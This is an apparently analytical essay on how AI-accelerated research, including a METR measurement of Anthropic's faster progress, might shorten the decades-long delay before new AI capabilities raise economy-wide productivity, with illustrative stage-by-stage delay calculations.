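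METR measured the pace of progress directly. Between August and October 2026, Anthropic gave it access to test scores for unreleased models, data on computing power, and staff for interviews. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that capabilities had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR widened the range to between 1.3 and 3 to allow for other uncertainties. It attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and little to faster growth in computing power. Taken literally, this means the pace without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times the old one.

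This is the best evidence so far that AI's effect on AI research is more than slight, but it has several weaknesses. The tests mostly cover tasks whose answers are easy to check, so they may exaggerate the improvement. Progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful to readers. The company's co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), says that publishing it could have shown other developers how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, but without the evidence outsiders can't check the result.

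METR's finding is consistent with the 9 percent estimate. Anthropic's computing power and staff were growing throughout the period, so its progress could speed up even if the loop was too weak to sustain itself.

The slow parts of the process also limit the gain. In informal polls, some Anthropic employees said the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast, yet the company's models improved only about twice as fast. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that AI agents at Anthropic spend around 80 percent of their session time waiting for people. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, checking code became the bottleneck once Claude wrote most of it.

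### From faster research to a more productive economy

Faster AI research might produce systems that are mainly good at AI research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that are useful in the rest of the economy, and show that the narrow ones could accelerate without the broad ones. The forum post *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* argues that this is likely, because systems need practice to become good at most tasks and AI companies lack the data for it. Often the data do not exist. A system can test a faster algorithm thousands of times a day, but it can't reorganize a hospital that often to learn which arrangement works.

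The objection is weaker if AI systems learn on the job, or if automated researchers find ways for them to learn from far less data. It would also matter less if most economic growth depended on a few kinds of work that AI could do well.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't Be Missed*, examines which kinds of work growth depends on. He imagines an economy in which AI can do any useful work, given enough computing power (compute), and divides work into bottleneck and accessory work. Bottleneck work is essential to growth because, without more of it, output can keep growing only if the price of that work rises indefinitely. Accessory work can stay the same while the economy grows. He suggests that producing energy, delivering goods and advancing science may be bottlenecks, while fine dining and the work of judges may be accessory.

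In the long run, AI does all the bottleneck work and output grows with compute. When AI also does the science, Restrepo finds that

growth of output = growth of compute × (1 + 1/β)

where β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If compute grew by 20 percent a year and β were 2, output would grow by 30 percent a year. That would be extraordinarily fast, but the rate would stay constant. Restrepo concludes that growth explodes only if compute does.

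That conclusion depends on his assumption that compute grows at a steady rate set outside the model. In his equations, output rises more than proportionally with compute. If a fixed share of output were spent on more compute at a fixed price, compute and output would both grow faster and faster. Cunningham and colleagues include a loop like this but expect it to work more slowly than the one through research.

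Restrepo's distinction helps to identify which slow organizations matter for a forecast of delay. National productivity can still rise quickly if courts and restaurants take decades to adopt AI, but it may not if electric utilities and freight companies take that long. But the firms in his model automate work as soon as they have a system that can do it and enough compute to make it worthwhile. They don't have to persuade anyone or wait for a regulator, so the model leaves out much of what slowed earlier technologies.

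Compute could still cause some delay. When compute is scarce, firms in the model first automate the tasks that need the least of it. Suppose an important task would become worth automating only after the supply of compute had grown a hundredfold. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months. At that rate, the wait would be just under four years. Shortages of electricity or money could lengthen the wait, but it would last decades only if growth slowed sharply.

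### A selection diagram for AI

This section forecasts the number of years between a new capability and a clear gain in productivity across the economy. In the diagram, research leads to a capability, developers turn it into products, people and firms use the products, firms reorganize, and national productivity rises. Competition affects research and products. Visible harm leads to rules, which affect products and reorganization.

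For AI, the diagram also needs arrows from this year's capability to next year's research, products and reorganization. The diagram for steam and electricity can include the same arrows, but there they represent little or no effect.

The earlier evidence calls for a selection node, marking a mechanism that may differ from the past, in five places:

- **Research**, because AI already does some of it.
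- **Products**, because developers under competitive pressure may release them early, though several companies delayed models in 2026.
- **Use**, because AI reaches customers over networks they already have.
- **Reorganization**, because AI may do some of the planning and training.
- **Rules**, because governments respond more slowly to harm that they cannot trace, and AI may change while they deliberate.

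National productivity itself doesn't need a node. The national gain is still the sum of the gains in different industries, weighted by their size.

With so many nodes and no observations of advanced AI, no transport formula can give the delay. The forecaster can only calculate the delay under stated assumptions.

### The calculation

Suppose that a technology's history divides into three stages. Developers need 5 years to turn a capability into reliable products, people and firms need 10 years to start using them widely, and firms need 25 years to reorganize around them. These numbers are invented, though their total of 40 years roughly matches the delay with electricity. If each stage starts when the one before it ends, the time for AI is

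T = t₁/s₁ + t₂/s₂ + t₃/s₃

where each t is the historical length of a stage and each s is how many times faster the stage goes with AI. **The results below illustrate how the assumptions interact. They are not a forecast.**

| Assumption | Products | Use | Reorganization | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything as in the past | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years | 40 years |
| Products 1.9 times as fast | 2.6 | 10 | 25 | 37.6 |
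| Products and use ten times as fast | 0.5 | 1 | 25 | 26.5 |
| Products and use ten times as fast, reorganization three times | 0.5 | 1 | 8.3 | 9.8 |

The row with a 1.9-fold speed-up uses METR's estimate for Anthropic, which measures progress in capabilities and may not apply to making products. A tenfold speed-up is much larger than anything METR measured. It resembles the prediction in the *From AGI to Superintelligence* chapter of *Situational Awareness* that automated researchers could fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less.

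Even so, the disputed speed-up in AI research, twofold or tenfold, has little effect on the total. If products and use took no time at all, T would still be 25 years. Raising the speed-up of products and use from tenfold to a hundredfold saves 1.35 years, about as much as making reorganization 6 percent faster. Tripling the speed of reorganization saves almost 17 years.

The threefold speed-up is therefore the assumption that most needs defending. Suppose that AI makes planning and training ten times as fast but cannot hurry the people who have to agree to the changes. The whole stage then goes three times as fast only if agreement used to take about a quarter of the time or less. For the invented firm in the section on adoption delays, it took two-fifths. With that share, reorganization takes 11.5 years and T is 13.

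The historical length matters as much as the speed-up, because the formula uses only the ratio of the two. If 15 of the 25 years went to waiting for cheap power and for old buildings to wear out, the stage would last 10 years for AI firms before any speed-up. T would then be 11.5 years even if AI didn't speed up reorganization at all. Someone could therefore expect a short delay either because they think AI will do the reorganizing or because they think much of the old delay had other causes.

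A forecaster who is unsure about the speed-up should calculate the time for each possible speed-up and then average the times. Suppose she thinks reorganization is equally likely to go at the old pace, which would take 26.5 years, or three times as fast, which would take 9.8. The average is about 18 years. Putting the average speed-up of two into the formula would give 14 years, which is too optimistic.

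### If the stages overlap

Firms often begin to reorganize before most of their competitors have adopted a technology. Suppose that, in the past, each stage began when the previous one was half finished and the whole process still took 40 years. Reorganization then began after 7.5 years and must have lasted 32.5 years instead of 25. If AI makes the first two stages ten times as fast, reorganization begins after nine months and ends after about 33 years. This speedup therefore saves about half as much time as it did without the overlap.

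AI could also keep improving while firms reorganize. Suppose reorganization begins at the historical pace and the pace doubles every five years. Work that used to take 25 years then takes about 10.8 years, and T is about 12.3 years. A forecaster who measured the speed of reorganization in the first year or two would see almost no change and might wrongly conclude that it would still take 25 years.

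This is the most plausible way for faster AI research to shorten the whole process. It requires improvement in both the broad capabilities that firms need and the narrow ones that researchers use. Agreement and regulation would also have to get faster, or they would come to account for most of the remaining time.

Faster research would also make the capability arrive sooner, and T does not include this effect. If the capability would otherwise be ten years away, doubling the pace of research would bring it, and everything that follows, forward by five years.

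### Which observations should change the forecast?

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* proposes that planners reconsider their assumptions about long timelines if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. That is a sensible trigger for revising forecasts of when a capability will arrive. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, suggest also tracking how much of the research budget goes to capital instead of labor. A company could test more directly whether better models speed up research by giving a newer model to randomly chosen research teams and comparing their progress with that of the others. If one more point on the capabilities index repeatedly raised research output by more than 15 percent, the case for a self-sustaining acceleration would be much stronger.

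The forecaster would learn little about reorganization from any of these observations, but more from the hours that people spend fitting AI into comparable firms. Suppose that planning and training make up three-fifths of reorganization, as in the earlier example, and that these hours fall by half. Reorganization would then take 17.5 years instead of 25. With products and use still ten times as fast, the forecaster should lower her estimate from 26.5 to 19 years.

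To justify an estimate near 10 years, the forecaster would also need evidence that agreement takes less time or matters less. The growth of new firms could provide it. If firms organized around AI from the start took a large share of sales in freight or energy within a few years, the economy might not have to wait for older firms. If they grew only in software, she would have little reason to lower her estimate for the whole economy.
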